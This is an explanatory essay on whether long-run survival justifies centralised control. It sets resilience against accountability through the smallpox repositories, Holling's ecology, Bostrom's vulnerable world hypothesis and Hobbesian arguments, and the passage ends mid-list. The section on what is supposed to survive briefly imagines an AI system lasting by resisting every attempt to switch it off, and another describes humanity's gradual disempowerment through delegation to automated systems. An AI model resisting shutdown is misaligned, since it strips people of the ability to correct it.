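# Can long-run survival justify centralised control? Resilience versus accountability

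## What do resilience, accountability and centralised control mean?

Political philosophers and researchers who study existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) debate whether long-run survival justifies centralised control. Some writers hold that a civilisation can last only if a small group or a single body keeps firm control over the most dangerous technologies. Their critics answer that such control makes it harder for everyone else to see what the controllers do, correct their mistakes and remove them from power. The dispute is centuries old in the case of states, and advanced AI has made it a practical one again.

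Smallpox, for example, killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. Only two laboratories now have the World Health Organization's approval to work with live variola, the virus that causes it: the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Russia's VECTOR. According to the CDC's Hutson in *Report on work with live variola virus*, a WHO committee votes on all such work every year. The committee dates from 1999 and has members from every WHO region. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* lists oversight of safety and security inspections at both repositories among the committee's duties. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, sits above the committee. The Assembly planned to have both stocks destroyed by June 1999 but postponed the date because researchers had not finished their work on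 diagnostic tests, antiviral drugs and better vaccines.

Few people would prefer a hundred laboratories, each deciding for itself. Suppose, though, that the committee met in secret, chose its own successors and could impose its rulings on every government by force. It might well guard the virus better. But if it came to trust a careless laboratory, or if its members found their own uses for the virus, outsiders would struggle to find out or to stop them. The real committee has nothing like that power. WHO cannot compel the American or Russian government, and the Assembly can change its mind, as it did in 1999.

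### Resilience

Resilience is the capacity to take a shock and keep, or recover, what matters. A system can be good at recovering quickly but poor at lasting, or the reverse, so the ecologist Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, named the two abilities separately. He used "stability" for the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable if it returns faster and swings less. He used "resilience" for persistence, the ability to absorb change while the relationships between the system's parts stay the same.

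Holling's best example is the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canada's forests that is usually very rare. When a run of dry years coincides with a forest full of mature balsam fir, the budworm multiplies faster than its predators can control and destroys the mature fir. Spruce and birch, which the fir had been crowding out, get room to grow, and young fir comes up among them. The budworm population runs short of food and collapses, and the forest slowly returns to a condition in which another outbreak can start. Six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s. The forest is highly unstable if stability is measured by fluctuation, yet the insect and the trees all persist, and Holling claims they do so because of the swings.

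A system that has persisted through large changes can still have limits that are not visible in advance. Holling also describes a small crater lake in Italy that stayed much the same while the land around it went from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC the Romans built the Via Cassia, which seems to have subtly altered the flow of water to the lake, and it suddenly changed into a nutrient-rich lake.

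Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, renamed the quick return to equilibrium "engineering resilience" and used "ecological resilience" for the size of disturbance that a system can absorb before its structure changes. He argued that people who manage for constancy often use up the capacity to absorb shocks. For example, wild herds in east and south Africa used to graze the grassland hard and then move on, which kept drought-resistant grasses alive beside more productive ones. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing. The land yielded more for a while, but the drought-resistant grasses lost ground, and a later drought could turn pasture into scrub. In the cases Holling studied, agencies also grew more short-sighted as they pursued efficiency, and the public lost trust in them.

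Holling's ecology does not settle whether tight control over, say, a virus makes a society weaker or stronger, and forests are in any case only an analogy for governments. Birds and mammals regulate their body temperature very tightly. By his figures, this narrows the range of internal temperature they can survive to about 20 degrees centigrade, against about 40 for cold-blooded land animals. Yet birds and mammals flourish. Tight control of one variable makes a system less able to withstand changes in that variable, but does not necessarily doom the system.

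### What is supposed to survive?

To describe something as resilient, we need to name both the condition that is to last and the disturbance it is to withstand. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues made this point in *From Metaphor to Measurement* (2001), where they asked researchers to specify resilience "of what to what?" They added that resilience can be undesirable, since polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient.

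Arguments about centralised control may concern the survival of a population, a state, a regime, an institution, a set of values or an AI system. People easily confuse these, especially when a ruler says that "the nation" is in danger. A state can outlive its regimes, meaning the particular people and rules in power. The French state has lasted through two empires and five republics since 1789. A regime can also survive at its population's expense, as North Korea's did during a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. An institution may keep its name and buildings after dropping its founders' purpose. Values can survive without a state, as Jewish law did for many centuries. An AI system lasts as long as someone or something keeps a copy of it and the machines to run it. If it lasted by resisting every attempt to switch it off, people would have lost the ability to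 correct it.

A population may survive and still lose something most people would consider essential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over civilisation's direction. This could happen if people and institutions delegate decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they erode the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. The paper treats this as an existential concern only if people permanently lose those means of revision, so a machine taking over a person's job is not enough.

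Whether something helps a society persist also depends on the period considered. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of iron axes, which probably helped early farming societies persist by letting them clear more forest and grow more food. Eventually they had cleared so much that leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil. A ruler who jails every capable rival may likewise keep a country calm for ten years but leave nobody fit to govern in the eleventh. Researchers who compare how long regimes last often use the hazard rate, the probability that a regime ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. A regime can have a low hazard rate whether the people under it live well or badly.

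### Accountability

Accountability began as something that rulers demanded of their subjects. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) observes that the direction has since reversed, and citizens now expect to hold the authorities to account. The older form still exists, though, and a government can audit everybody while answering to nobody.

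Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor might be a minister or an agency; the forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The relationship usually runs through three steps:

1. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct, and often to explain and justify it.
2. The forum can question the actor, about the information or about the conduct itself.
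3. The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

By "may", Bovens means that consequences must be possible, whether or not anyone imposes them. Without that possibility, the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they can come from a body other than the one examining the actor. An audit office, for example, often has no power to punish, so it exposes waste and leaves parliament to press the minister. For people who hold power over survival, the most important consequence is removal from power.

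Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, since publishing a document does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. But a forum can hardly hold anyone to account without information. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto system for licensing AI models that the Trump administration operates under a framework it had not released by mid-October 2026. It was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Officials may well explain themselves to somebody inside government, but the public has no published rules by which to judge their decisions.

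Accountability, in Bovens's sense, means that actors answer for what they have already done. Control is wider and includes directing conduct beforehand, through orders, budgets and laws, for example. The distinction is not sharp, because officials who expect to answer for a decision tend to adjust it in advance, and a forum with a veto can block a decision before it takes effect. It still matters a good deal for dangers on this scale. A court can punish a director whose laboratory released smallpox, but it cannot undo the release, and after an extinction no forum is left. Where harm is irreversible, more depends on checks made beforehand, such as licences, second signatures and the smallpox committee's annual vote. Scrutiny after the event is then useful mainly for near misses and small breaches, which give a forum something to judge while there is still time to prevent worse harm.

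Dispersed power is not automatically more accountable. Bovens discusses what political theorists call the problem of many hands, where a policy passes through so many committees and desks that outsiders cannot work out who is responsible for it. A single identifiable decision-maker is easy to blame, although there may be nobody who can act on that blame.

### Centralised control and its neighbours

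Centralised control means that one body makes the decisions that matter for survival and can enforce them on everyone else. Under dispersed control, many bodies hold such powers independently and none can overrule all the others. Most real arrangements fall between the two. The smallpox committee, for example, decides centrally about a single virus but depends on two governments to carry out its decisions.

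*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control takes more than authority. Whoever holds it must be able to sense what is happening, decide and intervene, and must have enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The paper also emphasises that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a world government might control every laboratory on Earth while no citizen had any control over it.

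Three other things resemble centralised control closely enough to cause confusion.

Coordination does not require a central authority. Two governments can coordinate by agreeing to inspect each other's laboratories, and either can withdraw. People who want stronger control see this freedom to withdraw as the arrangement's weakness, while those who fear what a single enforcer might do see it as the main attraction.

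State capacity is a government's power to carry out its decisions, such as collecting taxes, tracing an infection or inspecting a factory. A state can have high capacity even when parliament, courts and regions share the authority to use it, and a dictator who makes every decision may command an administration that barely works. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) separates a state's ability to act from its legitimacy, the basis on which others can justify its authority and hold it to account. It calls ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence". Even if survival requires a capable state, it does not follow that the state must be unaccountable.

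Power concentration is the share of power that a small group holds, whatever the formal arrangement. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. They report that NVIDIA accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Neither company has the authority to command the rest of the world, so this is heavy concentration without centralised control. Stead and Hobbs also distinguish between acquiring power, using it to disempower most people, and entrenching the result. An actor can become very powerful without disempowering anyone, and can disempower people for years without making it permanent.

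### Singletons and lock-in

The extreme case of centralised control is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and could effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and how territory is allocated. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a friendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, if nothing else were powerful enough to thwart it. Bostrom also allows for a moral code so widely shared and so well enforced that it coordinates the whole world, which takes "agency" well beyond its usual meaning and blurs the line between centralised control and coordination.

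A democratic world republic could also qualify as a singleton. Bostrom notes that a singleton need not be monolithic, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. In principle, this is consistent with the power to defeat every internal threat. Voters might replace the people in office while the order itself stayed beyond challenge, or the agency might have the power to suppress a challenge but not use it, which would require considerable restraint. Bostrom calls singletons potentially good, bad or neutral. All of them could solve global coordination problems, but all carry the risk he describes as "All the eggs are in one basket", because if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

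Lock-in is a state in which a set of rulers, rules or values becomes so stable that later people cannot change it. In the social sciences the word often means only that a choice has become hard to reverse, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists ordinary causes such as sunk costs, organisational routines and the difficulty of getting everyone to switch at once. *What is Lock-In?* largely adopts the researcher Lukas Finnveden's definition, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This definition applies whether the property is good or bad, and is broad enough to include the Great Wall of China. The essay then focuses on lasting features of human culture that would be harmful or oppressive, but allows that some lock-ins might be good, such as a permanent rule against banning criticism.

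Lock-in differs from mere durability because later people cannot change what is locked in. A constitution that every generation could amend but none wants to may last a long time without being locked in. Concentrated power is also different from lock-in, since a dictator may die without an heir. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats concentrated power and lock-in as separate dangers, but notes that some of the same developments could cause both.

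### When the two goods conflict

Firm control and accountability conflict under fairly specific conditions. They conflict when speed matters, because a body that must justify itself before it acts may act too late against a spreading pathogen. They also conflict when secrecy matters, because a full public account of how a pathogen works could help somebody make it. The conflict is sharper where any one of many independent actors could cause the disaster alone, since dispersed control then requires all of them to behave well all the time. The vulnerable world hypothesis, also Bostrom's, is the extreme version of that worry. Removing leaders can also be risky, because the guards at a repository may not know whose orders to follow during a contested change of leadership.

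Accountability supports resilience when the danger lies in the controlling body itself. The body may be wrong, or it may be captured, meaning that people or aims other than those it was meant to serve take it over. If nobody outside can detect and correct either problem, the body becomes a single point of failure, a part whose failure brings down the whole system. Accountability also supports resilience against slow dangers, because they leave time to learn. Carpenter and colleagues connect a society's capacity to adapt with institutions that make it easier to experiment and discover. A forum that can question and replace officials is one such institution, at least when it uses its powers well.

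Often both sets of conditions hold at once. Suppose an inspector finds a weak lock at one of the two smallpox repositories. If WHO publishes the finding, a thief can read it, but if WHO shows it to nobody, the laboratory's managers can leave the lock as it is. Showing it to a small group with security clearance partly solves both problems, provided that someone outside the group can check who joins it and how they use the information.

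## How does the argument from survival to centralised control run?

Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people need an overwhelmingly strong sovereign to protect them from one another. The best-known recent argument of this kind starts from technology. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if somebody invented a means of mass destruction that almost anyone could use. He does not number his premises, but they run roughly like this:

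1. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless much stronger policing and global governance are in place.
2. Technology will keep developing, because halting it everywhere is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe in itself.
3. Narrower measures, such as secrecy, deterrence and caution, would protect against some of these capabilities but not all of them.
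4. Extremely effective policing inside states, together with global governance that can bind the states themselves, would protect against most of them.
5. Both take years to build, and a new danger may allow only days.

So we have a reason to build both before any such danger appears. Bostrom thinks the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the first premise, and he leaves open whether that premise is true.

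### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose instead that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government had banned nuclear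 physics, the researchers it forced out would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered the method independently. The police could have confiscated some of the glass and batteries, but never all of them.

In Bostrom's optimistic version of this history, many cities are destroyed, the survivors live without glass or electricity, and the police may execute people on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic version, societies fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build one.

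### What the hypothesis says exactly

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom means by this a world order, like the present one, with three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
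- The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15% is about 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share. The threshold is still well short of existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose it because he wanted to know when the damage would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic control. He thinks that even people who are very suspicious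 of surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. An argument that control prevents extinction needs a stronger premise. Bostrom formulates one limited to existential catastrophe but does not pursue it.

He sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness trade off against each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bomb of a few kilotons, most cities might well survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.
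- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. In the Cold War, missile submarines allowed each superpower to retaliate after an attack, so neither gained much by attacking first. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, fear alone could have started a war.
- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions which would really warm the planet by about 3°C warm it by 15 or 20°C.
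- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology has a hidden danger and its users devastate civilisation by accident. The name refers to an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter. A real miscalculation shows how experts can miss such things. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected about six megatons and got fifteen, because they wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

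Central authority would help least against accidents of this last sort. By Bostrom's definition, even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms, and a world government could make the same mistake. He concedes in a note that world leaders with great surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to such errors.

### Why lesser measures fall short

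Stopping technology altogether would mean stopping inventive activity nearly everywhere, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers. Slowing dangerous technologies can delay the threat, but it does not solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

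Bostrom also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10%. Because nobody knows how many willing people it would take to cause a disaster with a future technology, he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If the number could be anything from one to ten thousand, the range spans four orders of magnitude. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the residual's old size and its new one. Those two sizes differ by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is about 8% of the range.

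Other measures have gaps too. Secrecy fails once somebody else rediscovers the idea. Governments can restrict access to rare materials such as plutonium, but not to common ones such as glass. Deterrence does not work on people who are willing to die. One laboratory's caution does little good if another is careless, and risk assessment lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it.

The remaining option is to watch people closely enough to stop them. But a government that could perfectly enforce its own laws might still refuse to cut emissions, and in a first-strike crisis the government is the danger, so global governance is needed as well. It would also deal with states that declined to police their own people. Bostrom writes that if one malicious release could kill billions, a country that refused continuous surveillance because its constitution protected privacy would resemble a failed state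 that shelters pirates and terrorists.

This is centralised control, but only over a narrow range of matters. The hypothesis supports a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle international disputes that could end in devastation. It gives no reason for a world body to run schools or set income tax. But it also doesn't require the body to be legitimate. Bostrom says the hypothesis would be satisfied if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency.

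### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" and gives its parts deliberately Orwellian names. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI systems interpret the video and sound in real time. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station", who can ask the wearer to explain or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation requires them. Software and human overseers check the officers for abuse.

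He calculates that continuous surveillance of everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost of watching one person for a year came to around $140. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a supposition about where falling prices could lead, not an estimate of the current cost. At that price, he thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

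His notes contain milder versions. In one, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. In another, the software sends an anonymised feed to a hundred random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them vote for further investigation. The second version would give outsiders a real part in the decision, but no way to remove the people who run the system.

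### Why not wait for the danger to appear?

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a black ball came into view and still have time to act. International agreement is slow even when everybody accepts that the danger is real. Despite decades under the threat of nuclear annihilation and well over $10 trillion spent worldwide on nuclear arms, governments achieved only limited disarmament. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours ahead. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result and a popular blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use it for mass destruction.

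A government might build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom quotes a warning from Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, that such an apparatus would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Bostrom acknowledges this risk, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests reducing it by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, an approach known as structured transparency. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic, but that even a well-run system might inspire others to build copies without its safeguards.

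The timing argument creates a problem for accountability. If the capacity has to exist before the danger is visible, the public must accept it without seeing the danger. In some cases officials could not show their evidence even if they had it, because explaining the danger would spread it. Bostrom mentions that opponents would call a government dangerously unaccountable if it used secret information to justify draconian measures. A similar belief led the American magazine *The Progressive* to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s.

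### What Bostrom claims, and what he doesn't

Bostrom concludes that there is a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason in favour that others may outweigh. He does not say whether they do. Readers often take the paper for a proposal to put the whole world under surveillance, which is an easy mistake because its summary states that a general defence against easy weapons of mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". That statement describes what such a defence would require, without recommending that it be built. Bostrom regards the hypothesis itself as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

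He also sets out the dangers of centralised control. Better tools of social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. A dominant ideology or an intolerant majority could impose itself on every part of life, and people who felt they were always being recorded might become bland and guarded. Global governance could create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Such a government could also drift from the public interest because it would be so remote from the people it governed. He suggests starting with partial measures in biotechnology, such as background checks in some laboratories and better protection for whistleblowers.

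The astronomer Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, disagrees with Bostrom about policy but defends him against the charge of promoting totalitarianism. He reads Bostrom's measures as raising the potential for totalitarian rule only in proportion to the size of the threat. This reading is fair to the text, but the proportionality is less reassuring in practice, since the people who judge the size of the threat may be the ones who would gain the powers.

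### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is allowing ever smaller groups to do ever more damage. Many people in technology were warning of this trend, citing guns, germs, planes and computer hacking, but he had yet to see a data series that showed it for any of these harms. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

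However, past trends are weak evidence about a technology nobody has invented. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide normally smothers it. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. The first chemists to understand this could set the deserts alight, despite having centuries of data in which fire was no problem.

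In a later essay, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, and he expects the answer to change with technology and institutions. He judges that bioengineering now plausibly lets smaller actors cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost than in 1960, when only the great powers could threaten humanity. Part of his evidence is an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, which spent only a few hundred dollars on further training of an open language model and made it far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic agent. However, helpful advice falls short of a finished weapon, and a single experiment doesn't provide the data series on actual harms that Hanson was looking for.

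Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". Some unlikely, extreme scenarios favour more governance and others favour less, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He complains that Bostrom looked for new benefits of governance but not for new dangers. Bostrom says he left out the familiar dangers because readers already knew them, not because he thinks them weak. One of his notes does describe a new danger. If AI police could put down any revolt and robots could replace workers, rulers would lose two of their present reasons not to kill their own people.

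### How many people would do it?

Critics point out that very few people want to devastate the world for its own sake, and that those who do may lack the skill and the allies. Terrorists with political aims are more common, but a government can sometimes bargain with them. Bostrom replies that people vary so much that some will do almost anything, whether from hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any punishment.

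How much this matters depends on how many people have access. If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of using a weapon, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 0.01% with 100 people, 1% with 10,000 and 63% with a million.

While a technology still needs rare skills or equipment, screening the few people who can use it removes most of the danger without the need to watch everyone else. Bostrom agrees that such screening could help for the first few years. The case for watching everyone depends on a weapon that millions of people could make, which is a much stronger condition than the existence of a dangerous technology.

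### Could defences do the job instead?

Good vaccines, masks and air filtration might stop an engineered pandemic without anyone wearing a tag. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. His defenders add that if masks would save us, the pathogen was never a black ball. That reply is correct, but if a black ball is by definition something that ordinary defences cannot stop, surveillance looks necessary largely because of the definition. Whether the urn holds any such ball remains an open question.

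Fire is an encouraging precedent. Nielsen points out that, rather than make matches safe, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, through building codes, better materials, and detection and response systems. He adds, half in jest, that laboratory space built for dangerous pathogens costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property, so a frightened society might be able to afford to secure its buildings. But he doubts that defence will keep up by itself, because starting a fire is much easier than protecting a city against one, and institutions are slow to build society-wide defences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as an open research question whether light regulation plus faster defensive technology could avoid catastrophe. It considers deterrence like mutual assured destruction inapplicable under that approach, so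 defenders would need an answer to every offensive technology.

Some critics go further and argue that faster progress overall is safer because it brings defences sooner. But a defence has to be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

Ćirković would rather identify the black balls before anyone draws them. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that governments could steer research away from the dangerous ones. Bostrom's modified urn already allows for this, with balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. But a detailed map would also help anyone looking for a dangerous technology, so somebody would have to decide who could read it.

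### Would the watchers stop the right people?

If the apocalyptic residual is one person in a million, it has about 8,000 members worldwide. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, officers would face eight million false alarms a year, or a thousand for every member of the residual, while those members studied how to fool the software. In Bostrom's design, officers could presumably resolve many of these alarms by asking a question over the audio link. He expects that a public which had lost several great cities would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. People who had suffered no such loss would surely be less willing, and they are the people the timing argument is about persuading.

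A deeper objection is that a body with the power to prevent disaster may lack the will to use it. Governments could already stop subsidising fossil fuels and wasteful farming, but many do not. A world body that nobody could challenge might put its own survival first. It might also keep the most dangerous technologies for itself, and Bostrom suggests that it could retain a nuclear arsenal as insurance against states that tried to break out. He writes that the first-strike problem becomes "trivial" with effective global governance, because the institution would prohibit the act. His defenders stress the word "effective" and say that he is describing what such a body could do, not predicting what a real one would do. This defence keeps the argument consistent, but the argument then gives no reason to expect that an effective body would stay effective or keep working to prevent disaster.

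Existing surveillance gives some grounds for worry. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that AI surveillance was spreading faster, and to more countries, than experts had commonly understood. He also found that even democracies with strong oversight frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. These findings are more relevant to abuse than to whether surveillance catches plotters, but Bostrom's safeguards depend on the kind of oversight that Feldstein found inadequate.

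Bostrom thinks that without a reliable way to settle international disputes, stronger domestic surveillance is at least as likely to raise the risk of a first-strike catastrophe as to lower it. He observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's capacity to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He also sees a much faster trend towards surveillance than towards effective global governance.

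### Would harsh rule create more enemies of civilisation?

Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule adds people to the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. He fears a vicious circle in which growing surveillance and policing radicalise more people, and so appear to justify more of the same. He cites political theorists on the nihilism of totalitarian movements, but his main case is fictional and he does not measure how large the effect might be.

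Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the effect would have to be large to matter much. If halving the residual cuts the risk by only 5 or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk only modestly, and a technology that needs a single willing person is about as dangerous either way. Ćirković answers that even an easy weapon probably requires a minimum number of people and some coordination between them, so recruits would matter more. Where the recruits are also matters, because a system of constant surveillance needs a very large staff, and an officer who had come to hate the regime could ignore an alarm.

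## Can an emergency justify unaccountable rule, and is the power given back?

Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in exile in Paris, after years of civil war in England. He blamed the war partly on the opinion that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared the powers of government. He thought that if two bodies can each raise taxes and command soldiers, they can settle a serious dispute only by fighting. He concluded that one body must hold all these powers, and that its subjects may not punish or dismiss it. That body could be a monarch or an assembly, provided nobody stood above it.

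Hobbes conceded that people might fear "many evil consequences" from unlimited power, but he thought the alternative, a perpetual war of everyone against their neighbours, was much worse. His main exception was that subjects may resist a sovereign who tries to kill them. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, points out that Hobbes leaves it unclear who decides whether the sovereign is still protecting anyone. People the sovereign fails have little recourse, because only a greater power can check it, and Hobbes often suggests that the only greater power may be God.

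John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people need protection from absolute rulers too. Accepting such a ruler for safety, he wrote, is like guarding against polecats and foxes but consenting to "be devoured by lions". He also thought a person was worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than under the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. Locke's named opponent was Robert Filmer, who traced the authority of kings back to Adam, but the objection applies to Hobbes too.

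Locke argued that in an emergency the executive could act for the public good without the law's permission, and sometimes against it, because legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything. The people would judge whether a ruler had used this power for their benefit, and could resist as a last resort.

Modern weapons weaken Locke's comparison. If any one of the 100,000 separate men could kill millions, scattered individuals might be as dangerous as an army. But his question about who judges the ruler is as hard to answer as before.

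### Environmental versions of Hobbes

In the 1970s several writers applied Hobbes's reasoning to pollution, population growth and scarcity. The American political scientist William Ophuls, who wrote the 1973 essay "Leviathan or Oblivion?", argued that liberal democracy had depended on abundance, which let governments leave people to pursue their own interests, and that once resources ran short, the same freedom would ruin everyone. He compared society to a ship on a dangerous voyage, whose passengers have good reason to leave command to the few who can sail.

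The economist Robert Heilbroner came to a similar view, with evident reluctance, in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974). He doubted that democratic publics would accept the necessary sacrifices and expected that only governments able to command much greater obedience could survive. The philosopher Hans Jonas started from a duty to future generations in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He wrote that people must act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He thought a well-meaning, well-informed autocracy would find it easier to impose unpopular restraint, but doubted that the communist states of his day, with their faith in industrial growth, would impose it.

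All three compared real democracies with a ruler who understood the problem and wanted to solve it. Ophuls's captain can sail, but the passengers in his analogy have no way to find such a captain or to replace a bad one. China's one-child policy shows what may happen when a government acts on such reasoning. Lazar and Wallace (2025) write in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* that the rocket scientist Song Jian pushed for the policy after encountering Western arguments about overpopulation. Officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations, yet economic growth explains the fall in China's birth rate better than the policy does.

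### Mittiga's argument from legitimacy

Mittiga, a political theorist, has given the most careful recent version. He distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, which includes securing food and water and preventing avoidable catastrophes. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways that its subjects can accept. What people accept has changed over time. Many now expect elections and individual rights, while earlier societies cared more about a ruler's religion or ancestry. In ordinary times a government can satisfy both levels. Mittiga is concerned with the times when it cannot:

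1. No government is legitimate unless it can protect its citizens, now and in the future.
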